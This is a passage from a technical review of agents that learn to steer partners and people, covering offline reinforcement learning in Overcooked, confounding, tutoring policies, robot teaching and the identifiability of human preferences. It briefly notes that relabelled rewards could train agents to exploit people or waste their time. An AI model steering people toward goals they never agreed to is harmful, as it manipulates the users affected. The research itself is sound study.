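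The population of training partners also shapes what behaviour an agent learns. In both studies of mixed groups, removing one type of partner turned cooperation into defection. A designer who leaves the update rule open therefore still makes an important choice by selecting the population, and that choice is harder to inspect than an equation. But a population can contain many update rules at once, unlike a single equation.

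Tests on unseen learners would show how far the trained behaviour carries over, but these studies contain few. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS separately against each type of opponent, so its success against LOLA comes from practice with LOLA. Khan and colleagues went further and froze Shaper before testing it in three ways:

- **New beginners.** Shaper met naive learners with new starting policies. The scores in the comparison above come from this test, but these partners used the same learning algorithm as those in training.
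- **A partner who stops learning.** In the prisoner's dilemma, the partner stopped updating after two episodes, which had never happened in training. Shaper noticed and switched to exploiting the partner's final policy, averaging −0.8. A version without memory across episodes averaged −1.25.
- **Other steering agents.** In the grid world, Shaper earned 7.3 with M-FOS as its partner and M-FOS earned 5.1, although each earned about 16 with a copy of itself. With the Good Shepherd, Shaper earned 28.6 and its partner 20.2.

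Khan and colleagues take the last test as a sign that Shaper's policies are robust, but the scores with M-FOS suggest otherwise because they are close to the 5.6 that two naive learners earn. None of the three tests involved a partner that learned by an unfamiliar rule.

The partners in the experiments with M-FOS, Shaper, FURTHER, ShapeLLM and in-context inference were all programs, so these studies provide no evidence that such agents can steer people. Training directly on people would be difficult because the method relies on resetting the partner. In its PPO version, M-FOS trained on batches of 4,096 courses of learning, each 100 episodes long, and a person who has been through one course can't begin the next as a beginner. The designer would need to use simulated people instead and decide how they learn, as RILI's designers did when they wrote rules for its simulated partners.

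## Learning to influence people from recorded human interaction

If a designer has records of how people responded to one another, an agent can learn from those records instead of learning from simulated people or practising on real ones.

Learning by trial and error on people is risky because the agent has to act before it knows what its actions will do. A car that brakes hard to find out how the driver behind will respond may cause a crash. Simulated people are safe to practise on, but they may not behave like real ones. Partly for this reason, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) used recorded data to train an AI adviser in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Designers had assumed, for instance, that explanations would help people judge when to rely on an adviser's recommendation, but in general they don't.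 An agent that practised on simulated people built on this assumption would learn to give explanations that don't help real people.

*Offline reinforcement learning* means learning a policy from a fixed set of recorded interactions, with no new trials during training.

### Learning values from a fixed set of records

Each record consists of a state $s$, the action $a$ that the agent took (or a person in the agent's role), the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$. The partner's reaction is part of what leads from $s$ to $s'$, so the basic method needs no separate model of the partner. The algorithm estimates $Q(s,a)$, the total discounted reward that follows if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts as well as possible from then on. It repeatedly moves each estimate towards the target

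$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a').$$

The maximum covers every possible action in $s'$, including those that nobody took there. Suppose three actions are all worth 10, but the network estimates 10 for the recorded action and 9 and 13 for the other two. The maximum is then 13, and the error spreads to the estimates for every state that leads to $s'$. An agent that could practise would soon try the overrated action, earn less than expected and lower its estimate. An offline learner never gets this correction, so its policy favours the actions it overestimates most.

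Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, reduce the problem by adding a penalty to the usual error. Their method, CQL, solves

$$\min_Q\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-r-\gamma\max_{a'}\bar Q(s',a')\big)^2\Big]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s,a')}-Q(s,a)\Big],$$

where the averages run over the records, $\bar Q$ is the estimate from the previous round and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the penalty. The logarithm is a smooth version of the maximum, so minimising it lowers whichever estimates are highest. In the example, 94% of the downward push falls on the estimate of 13. The last term pushes the recorded action's value up, but the squared error keeps that value close to what the records support. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial on the subject, describes the recorded actions as "anchored" in this way.

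The penalty is also a form of imitation. If a policy picks actions with probability proportional to $e^{Q}$, the second bracket is the negative log-probability of the recorded action under that policy. *Behaviour cloning*, which trains a network only to copy recorded actions, minimises the same quantity. CQL therefore mixes imitation with reward maximisation, and a higher $\alpha$ means more imitation.

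Kumar and colleagues prove that with a large enough $\alpha$, the estimate of a policy's average value is very likely not to exceed the true value. This protects the agent from untried actions in familiar states, but after deployment the policy can still lead to states that the records do not cover. This is a particular concern with people, because the agent's behaviour helps determine which situations arise.

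### Combining parts of different recordings

*Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Dragan and Levine, 2023) uses CQL to influence people in the two-player cooking game *Overcooked*. The players put three ingredients in a pot, let them cook, put the soup on a plate and deliver it for 20 points. If the person plates the soup, the agent can fetch ingredients for the next one. Players can only stand still, move in one of four directions, or interact with whatever is in front of them, so the agent can't ask the person to do this, but it can leave a plate on the counter near them.

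Nobody in the recordings did this deliberately. But people sometimes picked up a plate by mistake and put it down on a counter, and people sometimes picked up a plate that was lying nearby. *Stitching* means combining parts of separate recordings like these into behaviour that no single recording contains in full.

A simplified example shows how it works. The soup is ready, $\gamma$ is 0.9 per step, and the records contain three short sequences:

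| Recording | Situation | Action in the agent's role | What happens next | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent holds a plate | Puts it near the person | Plate is near the person | 0 |
| 1 | Plate is near the person | Picks it up again | Agent holds a plate | 0 |
| 2 | Plate is near the person | Goes to fetch ingredients | Person takes the plate | 0 |
| 2 | Person holds the plate | Keeps fetching ingredients | Person delivers the soup | 20 |
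| 3 | Agent holds a plate | Plates and delivers the soup alone, in five steps | Agent delivers the soup | 20 |

All estimates start at zero. The reward first raises the value of the last step in recording 2, then works backwards:

1. Fetching ingredients while the person holds the plate is worth 20.
2. Leaving the plate near the person and fetching ingredients is worth 0.9 × 20 = 18.
3. Putting the plate down is worth 0.9 × 18 = 16.2, because it leads to a situation in which the agent can earn 18.

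The third value combines information from both recordings. The players in recording 1 earned nothing, but they reached a situation from which the players in recording 2 went on to earn 20. Delivering the soup alone is worth only $0.9^4\times20=13.1$, and picking the plate up again is worth 14.6. The best policy is therefore to put the plate down, as in recording 1, and walk away, as in recording 2.

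Behaviour cloning would not reliably find this plan because it copies each action about as often as people took it. Training it only on high-scoring recordings could make it even less reliable. Recording 1 contains the only example of putting the plate down, and it would be excluded because it earned nothing.

Two recordings of a complex task rarely pass through exactly the same situation, so the network has to treat similar situations alike. This may matter more than passing values backwards. In *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025) trained agents to move boxes between neighbouring quarters of a grid, then asked them to move boxes to the diagonally opposite quarter. Methods that pass values backwards did slightly better than methods that learn only from complete returns, but using a larger network made a bigger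 difference. Every method got rapidly worse as the number of boxes grew, partly because an agent might move one box to its final quarter while others were still halfway, which never happened in training.

Hong and colleagues made the kitchen easier to learn by describing each state with 64 hand-chosen features. Most are relative positions, such as those of the nearest plate and the other player, so moments from different games look alike when these positions are similar. This probably helps with stitching, but it depends on the designer knowing which similarities matter.

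### Testing the agent with people

People usually play Overcooked sensibly, so Hong and colleagues deliberately collected some games with poor teamwork. They recorded 20 games between two people under the normal rules and five in which one player also earned a small bonus for moving ingredients to counters. The other player did not know about the bonus and could not easily predict what their partner would do. Each recording lasted 1,200 steps. For training, the researchers replaced all the rewards with those of the agent's target task.

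Ten people then played with the trained agents, for a total of 30 games of 400 steps with each method in each kitchen. Some games followed the normal rules. Others used new objectives, including one in which success depended on getting the person to plate the soup. The comparison included three other agents:

- behaviour cloning on all the recordings
- behaviour cloning on the 10 recordings with the highest rewards
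- Fictitious Co-Play, which learns in a simulator with partners that have trained by playing against themselves

CQL earned the highest average reward in every task. In one game, the agent put a plate near the person and left to fetch ingredients, and the person dropped an onion to plate the soup. Hong and colleagues checked that this tactic did not appear in the recordings.

This is good evidence for stitching, but it does not show that the people changed how they play. Hong and colleagues treat the person's policy as fixed in this experiment. A person who always picks up nearby plates will pick one up when the agent leaves it there, and will do the same next time. The agent can influence the person's actions by changing the situation, without changing the person's habits.

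### Following a strategy that changes during a game

The second experiment concerns the person's strategy. Soups made only of tomatoes were worth twice as much as other soups, but only the player in the agent's role knew this. That player could block the way to the onions until the other player went for tomatoes instead. Blocking for too long wastes time, so the agent has to notice when the person decides to switch.

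LILI estimates one latent strategy for each interaction, but here the strategy $z_t$ can change at every step. As in LILI, an encoder and a decoder learn the strategy together, but the encoder $\mathcal{E}$ reads only the recent history $h_t$. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t,z_t)\big]-\mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathcal{E}(z_t\mid h_t)\,\big\|\,\mathcal{E}(z_{t-1}\mid h_{t-1})\big)\Big].$$

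The first term rewards accurate predictions of the next state. The second penalises the difference between the current estimate and the *prior*, which is the encoder's own estimate from the step before. (At the first step, the prior is a standard bell-shaped distribution.)

Suppose $z$ is a single number and each estimate is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Moving the centre of the curve by $m$ then adds a penalty of $m^2/2$. A sudden move of 2 has a penalty of 2, so it is worthwhile only if it makes what happened next at least $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable. Four moves of 0.5 have a total penalty of only 0.5. The estimate can therefore follow gradual change easily but jumps only when the evidence is strong.

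In the kitchen, $z_t$ affects only the person's part of the next state, so Hong and colleagues simplified the decoder to predict the person's next action from $z_t$ alone. The encoder takes the last four states and outputs eight numbers. They then trained a version of CQL whose values and policy take $z_t$ as an extra input, a method they call latent offline RL.

The researchers recorded 20 games of 1,200 steps in each of two new kitchens where players could block each other. The same 10 people tested the agents, again for 30 games of 400 steps with each method in each kitchen.

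| Method | Information about the person | Average reward with people |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Current state only | Far below latent offline RL |
| Offline RL | Current state only | Far below latent offline RL |
| Memory offline RL | Recent states, fed directly to the policy | Well above the two methods without memory, but clearly below latent offline RL |
| Offline LILI | A latent strategy, estimated again at fixed intervals | Far below latent offline RL |
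| Latent offline RL | A latent strategy, estimated at every step | Highest |

The memory version had the same information as the latent one, so the difference must come from how the two learn. Hong and colleagues suspect that it helps to separate learning about the person from learning how to influence them. The amount of feedback may also matter. Each kitchen's recordings contain 24,000 steps, and nearly every step gives the encoder feedback on what the person did next, but rewards come only when somebody delivers a soup.

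The comparison with LILI is harder to interpret. To make LILI work offline, the researchers removed its ability to collect new data, and their version also lacks the penalty on sudden changes. This version does badly on recordings of people, but the result does not show which difference is responsible or how the original would do with live practice.

### How much the people changed

To check whether the latent agent was simply a better cook, Hong and colleagues paired every agent with a scripted partner that always fetched onions, whatever the agent did. All the methods scored about the same. The latent agent's advantage therefore depends on a partner who responds to it.

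The control does not distinguish influencing a person from reacting to them, though. An agent that can tell where a person is heading might score higher just by staying out of their way and doing whatever they leave undone. This ability would help little with a partner that always does the same thing. Counting how often people chose tomatoes with each agent would be a more direct test. Hong and colleagues instead describe one game in which the agent blocked the onions until the person went for tomatoes.

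In both experiments, teams also earned much more in the last 100 steps of a game than in the first 100. Hong and colleagues argue that this rise shows people had changed their behaviour, since the latent agent changes its own only when its partner does. Part of the rise would probably happen anyway, because the pots start empty and the first soup takes time to make. People also improve with practice. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), which presents software for such experiments, people who played Overcooked with a trained agent gradually made a larger share of the deliveries. The differences between methods are stronger evidence of influence than the rise within a game, since practice and empty pots affect every method.

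Any influence in these experiments was also brief. In *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, 2,400 steps took four minutes. At that speed, a game of 400 steps lasts 40 seconds, and the four states that the encoder reads cover less than half a second. That is long enough to show whether somebody is walking towards the onions, but not whether they have come to trust the agent. The prior does not extend the encoder's memory, because it shapes the encoder during training and is not an input during play.

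The agent also had no incentive to cause a lasting change in people, because its objective counts only rewards within the game. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, even a reward 400 steps away counts for less than 2% of its full value. To plan for the following day, an agent would need recordings of the same people across days and an objective that includes the later rewards. The experiments show that an agent can learn from recordings to redirect people within a short game, but they do not test whether the people learn anything lasting.

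### Responses that the records do not contain

Stitching can combine recorded responses in new ways, but it cannot supply a response that nobody gave. Suppose players in the recordings blocked each other once or twice per game. An agent that has learned that blocking works may do it 10 times, and the person may get annoyed and push back or stop cooperating. Each block resembles something in the recordings, so the penalty in CQL hardly discourages it. The person's state of mind after the ninth block is unlike anything in the recordings, but the features do not describe it.

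The recordings also show how people respond to other people. Someone who gives way to a human partner may be less patient with a program, or may trust it more. Measuring the difference requires new data from people interacting with the agent.

Designers can make gaps less likely by deliberately collecting varied behaviour. Buçinca and colleagues did this for an adviser that helps people choose between two sets of exercises for a fictional client. The adviser could give no help, an explanation, a recommendation with an explanation, or help on request, and the researchers chose among these options partly at random. They described each situation with one of 64 states, giving 256 combinations of state and type of help. They recorded 142 people making 24 decisions each, an average of 13 decisions per combination. Random choice is acceptable when the worst outcome is unhelpful advice about exercise,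 but a designer could not collect data about motorway braking this way.

### Hidden reasons for the recorded actions

A recorded action can also look better than it is. The records may omit some of people's reasons for choosing an action, and an omitted reason that also affects the outcome is an *unobserved confounder*. The outcomes recorded when people chose the action can then differ from what would happen if the agent took it.

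*Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) demonstrates the problem using the video game *Pong*. An expert program hits the ball towards the centre only when its opponent is stuck in a corner and cannot return the shot. A second program learns from recordings in which the opponent is hidden. Centre shots nearly always win in these recordings, so the second program overrates them. Standard learning algorithms failed to learn an effective policy from this data.

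The same thing could happen with the plate. Suppose that half of all partners are attentive and take a plate left nearby 90% of the time, while the other half are busy and take it 10% of the time. Suppose also that the recorded players could see which kind of partner they had and left a plate only for attentive ones, but the records don't include this information. In the records, leaving a plate works 90% of the time. If a failed attempt earns nothing, the plan appears to be worth 0.9 × 16.2 = 14.6, which is more than the 13.1 for delivering the soup alone. But an agent that leaves a plate for every partner will succeed only 50% of the time, so the plan is worth 8.1 and the agent should deliver the soup alone.

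More recordings of the same kind would only make the agent more confident in the wrong figure. Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026) point out in *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* that this problem is separate from the one CQL addresses. CQL's penalty lowers the values of actions missing from the records, but here the records include the action and omit only the reason for it. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) notes that an action's true effect generally can't be worked out from such data without further causal assumptions or extra information.

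One response is to plan for the worst case that fits the data. Li and colleagues use the recorded outcomes for the situations in which people took the action, and assume the worst possible outcome for the rest:

$$\text{lower bound}=P(a\mid s)\times\text{recorded value}+\big(1-P(a\mid s)\big)\times\text{worst possible value}.$$

The recorded players left a plate in half of all cases, so the bound is 0.5 × 14.6 + 0.5 × 0 = 7.3, just below the true value of 8.1. An agent that used this bound would correctly deliver the soup itself. In 12 video games with hidden information, a learning algorithm based on the bound did consistently better than the standard one. However, the bound can make an agent too cautious. If busy partners took the plate as readily as attentive ones, the bound would still be 7.3, and the agent would never try a tactic that works.

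The better remedy is to collect data in which the hidden reasons cannot affect the choice, for example by random assignment, as in the study of exercise advice. The bonus in Hong and colleagues' first experiment probably also helped a little, because it gave one player a reason unrelated to the partner's attentiveness to put ingredients on counters.

### Reusing recordings for a different goal

Hong and colleagues could include the games with the bonus because a computer can recalculate the rewards afterwards, which is called *reward relabelling*. If the records show when each soup was delivered, the designer can ignore the bonus and award 20 points per soup, as in the normal game. *Conservative Data Sharing for Multi-Task Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the general procedure, in which the designer takes recordings from one task, scores them with a second task's reward function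 and adds them to the second task's data. *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) finds that setting the reward to zero can work well when the right reward is unknown.

Relabelling changes the scores but not what people did, and a player who earned a bonus for moving onions may have ignored a plate they would otherwise have picked up. This matters less in the first experiment, because the partner whose responses the agent needed to learn did not know about the bonus.

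The new reward must also depend on something in the records. Cameras and game logs can show that a soup was delivered, but not whether a person has become a better cook. To reward that improvement, the designer has to test people later without the agent's help.

Relabelling also lets a designer choose a goal that the recorded people never agreed to. The same responses could train an agent to help people or to exploit them. Hong and colleagues warn that an agent with the wrong objective could make people perform worse, and give recommender systems that waste people's time as an example.

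### Changing what people do later

Buçinca and colleagues did measure later performance. Each participant answered some questions without help at the start, middle and end of a session. The researchers trained policies to maximise

$$(1-\lambda)\,p+\lambda\,d,$$

where $p$ is 1 if the person answers the current question correctly, $d$ is 1 if they later answer an unaided question on the same concept correctly, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. Because the recorded sessions were already complete, the researchers could credit each piece of help with the later test result.

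Buçinca and colleagues tested the policies in two experiments, with 316 and 964 people. Policies designed to improve immediate accuracy reliably did so. The policy designed to improve learning produced significantly more learning than the accuracy policy only in the first experiment, and only among people who scored low on a questionnaire about how much they enjoy thinking hard. The larger experiment did not replicate this result, which suggests that any effect is small or depends on the circumstances. Buçinca and colleagues attribute the weak results to a weak signal in the data and a lack of types of help that reliably teach people anything. A better algorithm cannot produce lasting change if none of the available types of help does.

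A more recent study, *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (Islam, 2026), found a change in what people chose to do. It tested two policies in a program that teaches probability to university students. For each problem, students could choose to solve it alone, study a worked example or work through it with the tutor. The policy replaced any choice that differed from its own. The first policy was trained with CQL on the records of 2,716 students, with their gains between tests as the reward. The second imitated the choices of 244 earlier students and gave more weight to those who had learned more.

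The CQL policy overrode 66.7% of choices, mostly in favour of worked examples, while the imitation policy overrode 28.2%, mostly in favour of solving the problem alone. Each policy had 39 students, assigned at random. The two groups made similar first choices, but their later choices diverged:

| Students' own choice | CQL, first problem | CQL, next nine | Imitation, first problem | Imitation, next nine |
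|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solve alone | 56.4% | 41.6% | 51.3% | 62.7% |
| Worked example | 15.4% | 26.5% | 20.5% | 21.9% |
| Work with the tutor | 28.2% | 31.9% | 28.2% | 15.4% |

Students made these choices before any override, so the results show a change in the students and not just in what the program gave them. In both groups, the option the policy favoured became more popular. The reported significance ($p<0.001$) is probably overstated, because it treats 351 choices in each group as independent when they came from only 39 students. The study also has no group that made free choices without overrides, so it can't show how much each policy contributed to the difference.

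Neither policy aimed to change students' preferences, and the change did not clearly help those in the CQL group. They scored 0.842 out of 1 on the final test, compared with 0.846 for students who got randomly chosen activities and 0.908 for the imitation group. On a measure that adjusts for earlier scores, the CQL group's average gain was higher than the random group's, at 0.485 against 0.331, but a few students with very large losses pulled down the random group's average.

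Hidden causes may partly explain why the CQL policy did not do better. Its records included problems where students had chosen the activity themselves, and a student's motivation can affect both that choice and how much they learn. Islam suggests a related explanation, that effort and test-taking habits made the reward noisy. Either problem could lead the policy to credit worked examples with gains that had other causes, and then to override students who would have learned just as much from their own plan.

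## What a learned model reveals about how a person learns

The tutoring policy changed which activities students chose, but it contains no account of how a student comes to prefer worked examples. It only ranks the options by the reward that should follow. A separate model of the partner ought to tell a designer more. How interpretable it is depends on how well it answers three questions:

- What does the model's state mean?
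- What would change it?
- When would the model fail?

The Bayesian model of the commuting driver answers all three questions. Its state is the driver's belief that the car is careful, and an unexplained stop lowers that belief by the amount Bayes' rule gives. The model fails if the driver has some other possibility in mind, such as faulty brakes. A learned model may predict the driver better without answering these questions.

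### Why a latent strategy has no fixed meaning

Take a latent-strategy model with an encoder $\mathcal{E}$, strategy dynamics $f$ and a decoder $\mathcal{D}$. Let $g$ be any invertible map, meaning a function that another function $g^{-1}$ can undo exactly. Now build a second model that uses $\tilde z=g(z)$ in place of $z$:

$$\tilde{\mathcal{E}}(\tau)=g(\mathcal{E}(\tau)),\qquad \tilde f(\tilde z,\tau)=g\big(f(g^{-1}(\tilde z),\tau)\big),\qquad \tilde{\mathcal{D}}(s,a,\tilde z)=\mathcal{D}(s,a,g^{-1}(\tilde z)).$$

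The second model's prediction for the next interaction is

$$\tilde{\mathcal{D}}\big(s,a,\tilde f(\tilde z,\tau)\big)=\mathcal{D}\big(s,a,g^{-1}(g(f(z,\tau)))\big)=\mathcal{D}\big(s,a,f(z,\tau)\big),$$

which is exactly the first model's prediction. The two models fit every possible recording equally well, so more data cannot help anyone choose between them.

Suppose the first model describes a driver with two numbers, one for trust in the car and one for hurry. The second model stores the sum and difference of those numbers.

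| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| What the two numbers are | Trust, hurry | Trust + hurry, trust − hurry |
| Driver on Monday morning | 0.6, 0.2 | 0.8, 0.4 |
| Formula for the chance of following | 0.5 + (first − second)/2 | 0.5 + second/2 |
| Prediction for Monday | 70% | 70% |
| Effect of gentle braking | Adds 0.1 to the first number | Adds 0.1 to both numbers |
| Driver on Tuesday morning | 0.7, 0.2 | 0.9, 0.5 |
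| Prediction for Tuesday | 75% | 75% |

Gentle braking changes only one of the two numbers describing the driver in the first model, but changes both in the second. Nothing in LILI's training favours representing trust and hurry separately over mixing them, so a designer who looked only at the learned numbers could reach different conclusions about how braking affects a driver, depending on which model training happened to produce.

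Real networks cannot represent every invertible map exactly, but they can easily represent linear ones like this, because the encoder's last layer and the decoder's first layer can absorb them. Extra penalties narrow the choice of map a little. For example, RILI's penalty pulls its vectors towards a standard bell-shaped distribution, which fixes their typical size. But that distribution is the same in every direction, so the penalty does not by itself single out any direction as meaningful.

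Distances between strategies are just as arbitrary. If the second model multiplied trust by 10, a small change in trust would look like a large change of strategy, even though the model's predictions stayed the same. This may be one reason SILI's stability reward worked poorly with distances. The version with categories avoids the problem because renaming categories doesn't change whether two interactions belong to the same one.

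*Probing* can still recover some of the information in $z$. The designer measures a quantity such as trust separately, then fits a simple function, usually linear, that estimates it from $z$. In the example, a probe for trust would use the first number in one model and half the sum of both numbers in the other, and it would be equally accurate in each. If the probe is accurate on drivers who were not used to fit it, then $z$ carries information about trust, though the model may not rely on that information. To test whether it does, the designer can shift $z$ in the direction that the probe identifies and see whether the predicted behaviour changes.

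Probing $z$ requires something to compare it with. For simulated partners, this can be the rules their designer wrote, but for people it has to be measured separately, for example with a questionnaire about trust. If trust and familiarity with the car always rise together in the data, a probe for one will also work as a probe for the other.

Some properties do not depend on the choice of $g$: whether the partner settles down if the agent keeps doing the same thing, which interactions leave the strategy unchanged, and whether two histories lead to the same strategy. A designer can determine these from any version of the model, and they may matter more for planning than naming each number.

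### Giving the state a meaning in advance

Tian and colleagues' approach falls between latent strategies and written-down update rules. The person's internal model $\theta_H$ has a known meaning, and only the way it changes is learned. For a robot arm, $\theta_H$ includes the person's estimate of how strongly the arm responds to commands.

The meaning holds because the designer fixes the link between $\theta_H$ and behaviour. In a latent-strategy model, the decoder can adjust to cancel any change in $z$. Here the corresponding part is a formula that training cannot touch, so doubling every estimate would change the predicted actions and spoil the fit. The formula is

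$$P(u\mid x;\theta_H)\;\propto\;e^{Q_H(x,u;\theta_H)},$$

where $Q_H$ is the total reward that the person would expect from action $u$ in state $x$ if $\theta_H$ were true. People mostly choose actions that look good to them, and make small mistakes more often than large ones.

The recordings contain states and actions but no internal models. Training looks for the update function $f_w$ and the starting estimate $\theta_H^0$ that make the recorded actions most probable:

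$$\max_{w,\;\theta_H^0}\;\sum_{\text{recordings}}\;\sum_{t}\log P(u^t\mid x^t;\theta_H^t)\qquad\text{with}\qquad \theta_H^{t+1}=f_w\big(\theta_H^0,\,x^{0:t+1},\,u^{0:t}\big).$$

The superscripts $0\!:\!t$ mean everything from the start up to step $t$. The function $f_w$ is a transformer, the kind of network used in most language models. At each step it receives the state, the person's action and the state that followed, and outputs the next estimate, which was two to four numbers in these experiments.

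This would normally take far too much computation, because each new value of $\theta_H$ gives the person a new $Q_H$, and finding that $Q_H$ means solving a reinforcement learning problem at every step of every recording. Tian and colleagues therefore approximate the physics as linear, $x'=Ax+Bu$, and the reward as quadratic, $-x^\top Wx-u^\top Ru$, where $W$ sets the penalty for being away from the target and $R$ the penalty for effort. Control theory gives an exact solution for this case. The best action is $-Kx$, where $K$ comes from a standard formula (the Riccati equation), and the person's actual actions follow a bell curve centered on it. The solution also has known derivatives, so ordinary gradient methods can train the transformer.

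A one-dimensional example shows how to infer a person's internal model from their actions. Let $x$ be the arm's distance from its target, and let a command $u$ move the arm by $bu$. The person's internal model is their estimate of $b$, and they weigh squared distance and squared effort equally.

| Person's estimate of $b$ | Strength of command per unit of distance ($K$) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 |
| 0.75 | 0.69 |
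| 0.5 | 0.78 |

Someone who expects the arm to respond fully gives gentler commands than someone who expects it to be sluggish. If a person's commands strengthen from 0.62 to 0.78 during a session, the model infers that their estimate of the arm's responsiveness has fallen from 1 to 0.5. The transformer must then identify which observations caused the fall.

To plan, the robot treats $x$ and $\theta_H$ together as the state of an ordinary decision process. The transformer predicts how the robot's actions will change $\theta_H$, and PPO trains a policy on interactions that this model generates. The robot and the person share control, with each contributing half of the command $u$ that the arm carries out. For teaching, the robot's reward is

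$$-\|\theta_H-\theta^*\|^2-\|u-u_H\|^2,$$

where $\theta^*$ is the truth about the arm and $u_H$ is the person's command. The robot gains by correcting the person's estimate and loses by interfering.

### Simulated learners and a real robot arm

Tian and colleagues knew the true $\theta_H$ in simulation, so they could check the model against it. They first simulated people who knew what they wanted but misjudged a machine, either a lunar lander or a robot arm with a faulty motor that made it lag in one direction. Some simulated people learned by gradient steps. Others, called threshold learners, did the same but ignored any observation whose gradient was too small. The researchers used 50 recordings from each environment.

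As the model fit the recorded actions better, the error in the inferred $\theta_H$ fell for both kinds of learner. A robot that planned with the learned rule corrected people's estimates about as fast as one that knew the true rule, and significantly faster than practice alone or random interference. It stopped intervening once the person understood the machine, except in the case of the threshold learner with the robot arm. That learner ignored the last small errors, so the robot kept intervening.

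In a second set of simulations, the robot was rewarded for finishing a task with little interference, but not for teaching. In one task, the simulated person wanted to put an object in one of three trays, unaware that only one had room. In another, the person wanted to reach straight for a cup, although approaching from above would grip it more reliably. The simulated learners updated by gradient steps or Bayes' rule, and for a Bayesian learner choosing a tray, $\theta_H$ was a set of probabilities. The robot pushed harder at first, changed the person's mind and then helped less. A robot that treated people's aims as fixed never pushed hard enough to change them, and eventually carried out the person's commands.

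These results show that one network can recover several update rules. They do not test the link between $\theta_H$ and action, because the simulated people had quadratic rewards and chose actions using the same kind of formula that the model assumes.

In the study with people, participants steered a real robot arm to four goals in a diamond pattern by making hand gestures in front of a webcam. Software gave the arm a bias along one of two axes. Tian and colleagues fitted the update rule to recordings of 12 people who learned without help, then tested the robot's teaching on 10 others. Each of the 10 used a teaching robot with one bias and a passive robot with the other.

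The teaching robot exaggerated the bias at first, so that people noticed it sooner. People's own commands were significantly closer to optimal with the teaching robot than with the passive one ($F(1,19)=12.943$, $p=0.001$). Evidence for the predicted faster learning, which should appear as a growing difference between the first and second halves, was weaker ($p=0.098$). The robot was supplying half of the control during these measurements, so they do not show how well people would do alone afterwards.

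Nobody observed $\theta_H$ in these participants. Their commands improved, as one would expect if they had formed a more accurate idea of the arm, but they could also have adjusted to the robot's help without learning much about the arm. On the questionnaire, participants did not report that they understood the arm better ($p=0.299$) or controlled it more easily ($p=0.689$) with the teaching robot. Tian and colleagues suggest that the sessions were too short for people to notice a difference. A more direct test would be to ask people, before and after teaching, to predict where the arm will go after a given command.

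The model's state has a clear intended meaning, but it is harder to tell what would change that state, because the update rule is encoded in the transformer's weights. A designer can feed the transformer invented observations and watch the estimate change, but this reveals individual responses, not a general rule. The training data came from people who practised without help, so the transformer's forecasts for people who face an exaggerated bias are extrapolations.

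### The same actions can fit different goals and learning rules

A change in preferences could also explain why the commands get stronger in the one-dimensional example. Suppose a person still believes that $b=1$ but minds the effort only 36% as much as before. The same equations give $K=0.78$, the same value as for a person who now thinks the arm is sluggish, and the scatter of their commands around the average is also identical. No number of recordings of this task would show whether the person's beliefs or preferences had changed.

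If the true value of $b$ is 0.5 but a teaching robot assumes the effort weight is fixed, it will conclude that the second person now understands the arm. It will then stop teaching, even though that person still misunderstands it.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a much more general result. It describes a person by a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns any reward function into behaviour and contains all of the person's biases. A state can include the whole history, so the planner can also contain the person's learning rule. An observer sees only the resulting policy, $\pi=p(R)$.

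For any policy $\pi$ and any reward function $R$, some planner produces $\pi$ from $R$, because a planner $p$ can ignore the reward and always output $\pi$. Other pairs of planner and reward fit the same behavior equally well. The person might be perfectly rational and want to do exactly what they do at each moment, or they might want the opposite and always choose the worst action for getting it. In general, if $(p, R)$ fits, so does the pair made of the reward $-R$ and a planner that flips the sign of its reward and then applies $p$.

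Armstrong and Mindermann show that the usual scientific preference for the simplest explanation that fits does not help here. They measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Degenerate pairs, such as one whose planner ignores its reward, are among the simplest, and a sensible pair is about as complex as its reversed version. They also argue, less formally, that a sensible account of a person needs a lot of extra detail about which mistakes the person makes and how strongly.

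The problem also arises in practice. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, trained neural networks to infer what simulated people wanted from how they moved around a grid. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to temptation, and each type also had a version that acted partly at random. The researchers then planned with the inferred goals and measured how much of the possible reward this earned. They also tested how well each model predicted actions after the grid's walls had moved.

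| How the model treats the person's planning | Share of possible reward, average over 12 types | Correct action predictions for the perfect planner |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes perfect planning | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| Assumes perfect planning with random errors | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| Learns it first from tasks with known goals | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| Learns it together with the goals, starting from near-perfect planning | 86.4% | 63.6% |
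| Learns it together with the goals, without that starting point | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The last model predicted actions best for all 12 types of person, beating the same method with a sensible starting point by 5 to 9 percentage points. But the goals it inferred were almost worthless, earning the same 2.6% for every type. This suggests that the planner had captured nearly all the information and that the inferred goals hardly depended on the behaviour. A designer who chose among these models by prediction accuracy alone would have picked the one that had learned least about what people wanted.

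### What can break the tie

Armstrong and Mindermann think the task may still be possible. People judge one another's aims and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions that do not come from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a few of them will be enough. Each successful method in the grid experiment uses one such assumption, either that people are close to rational or that their goals in some tasks are known. These methods also all assume that a person plans the same way across similar tasks.

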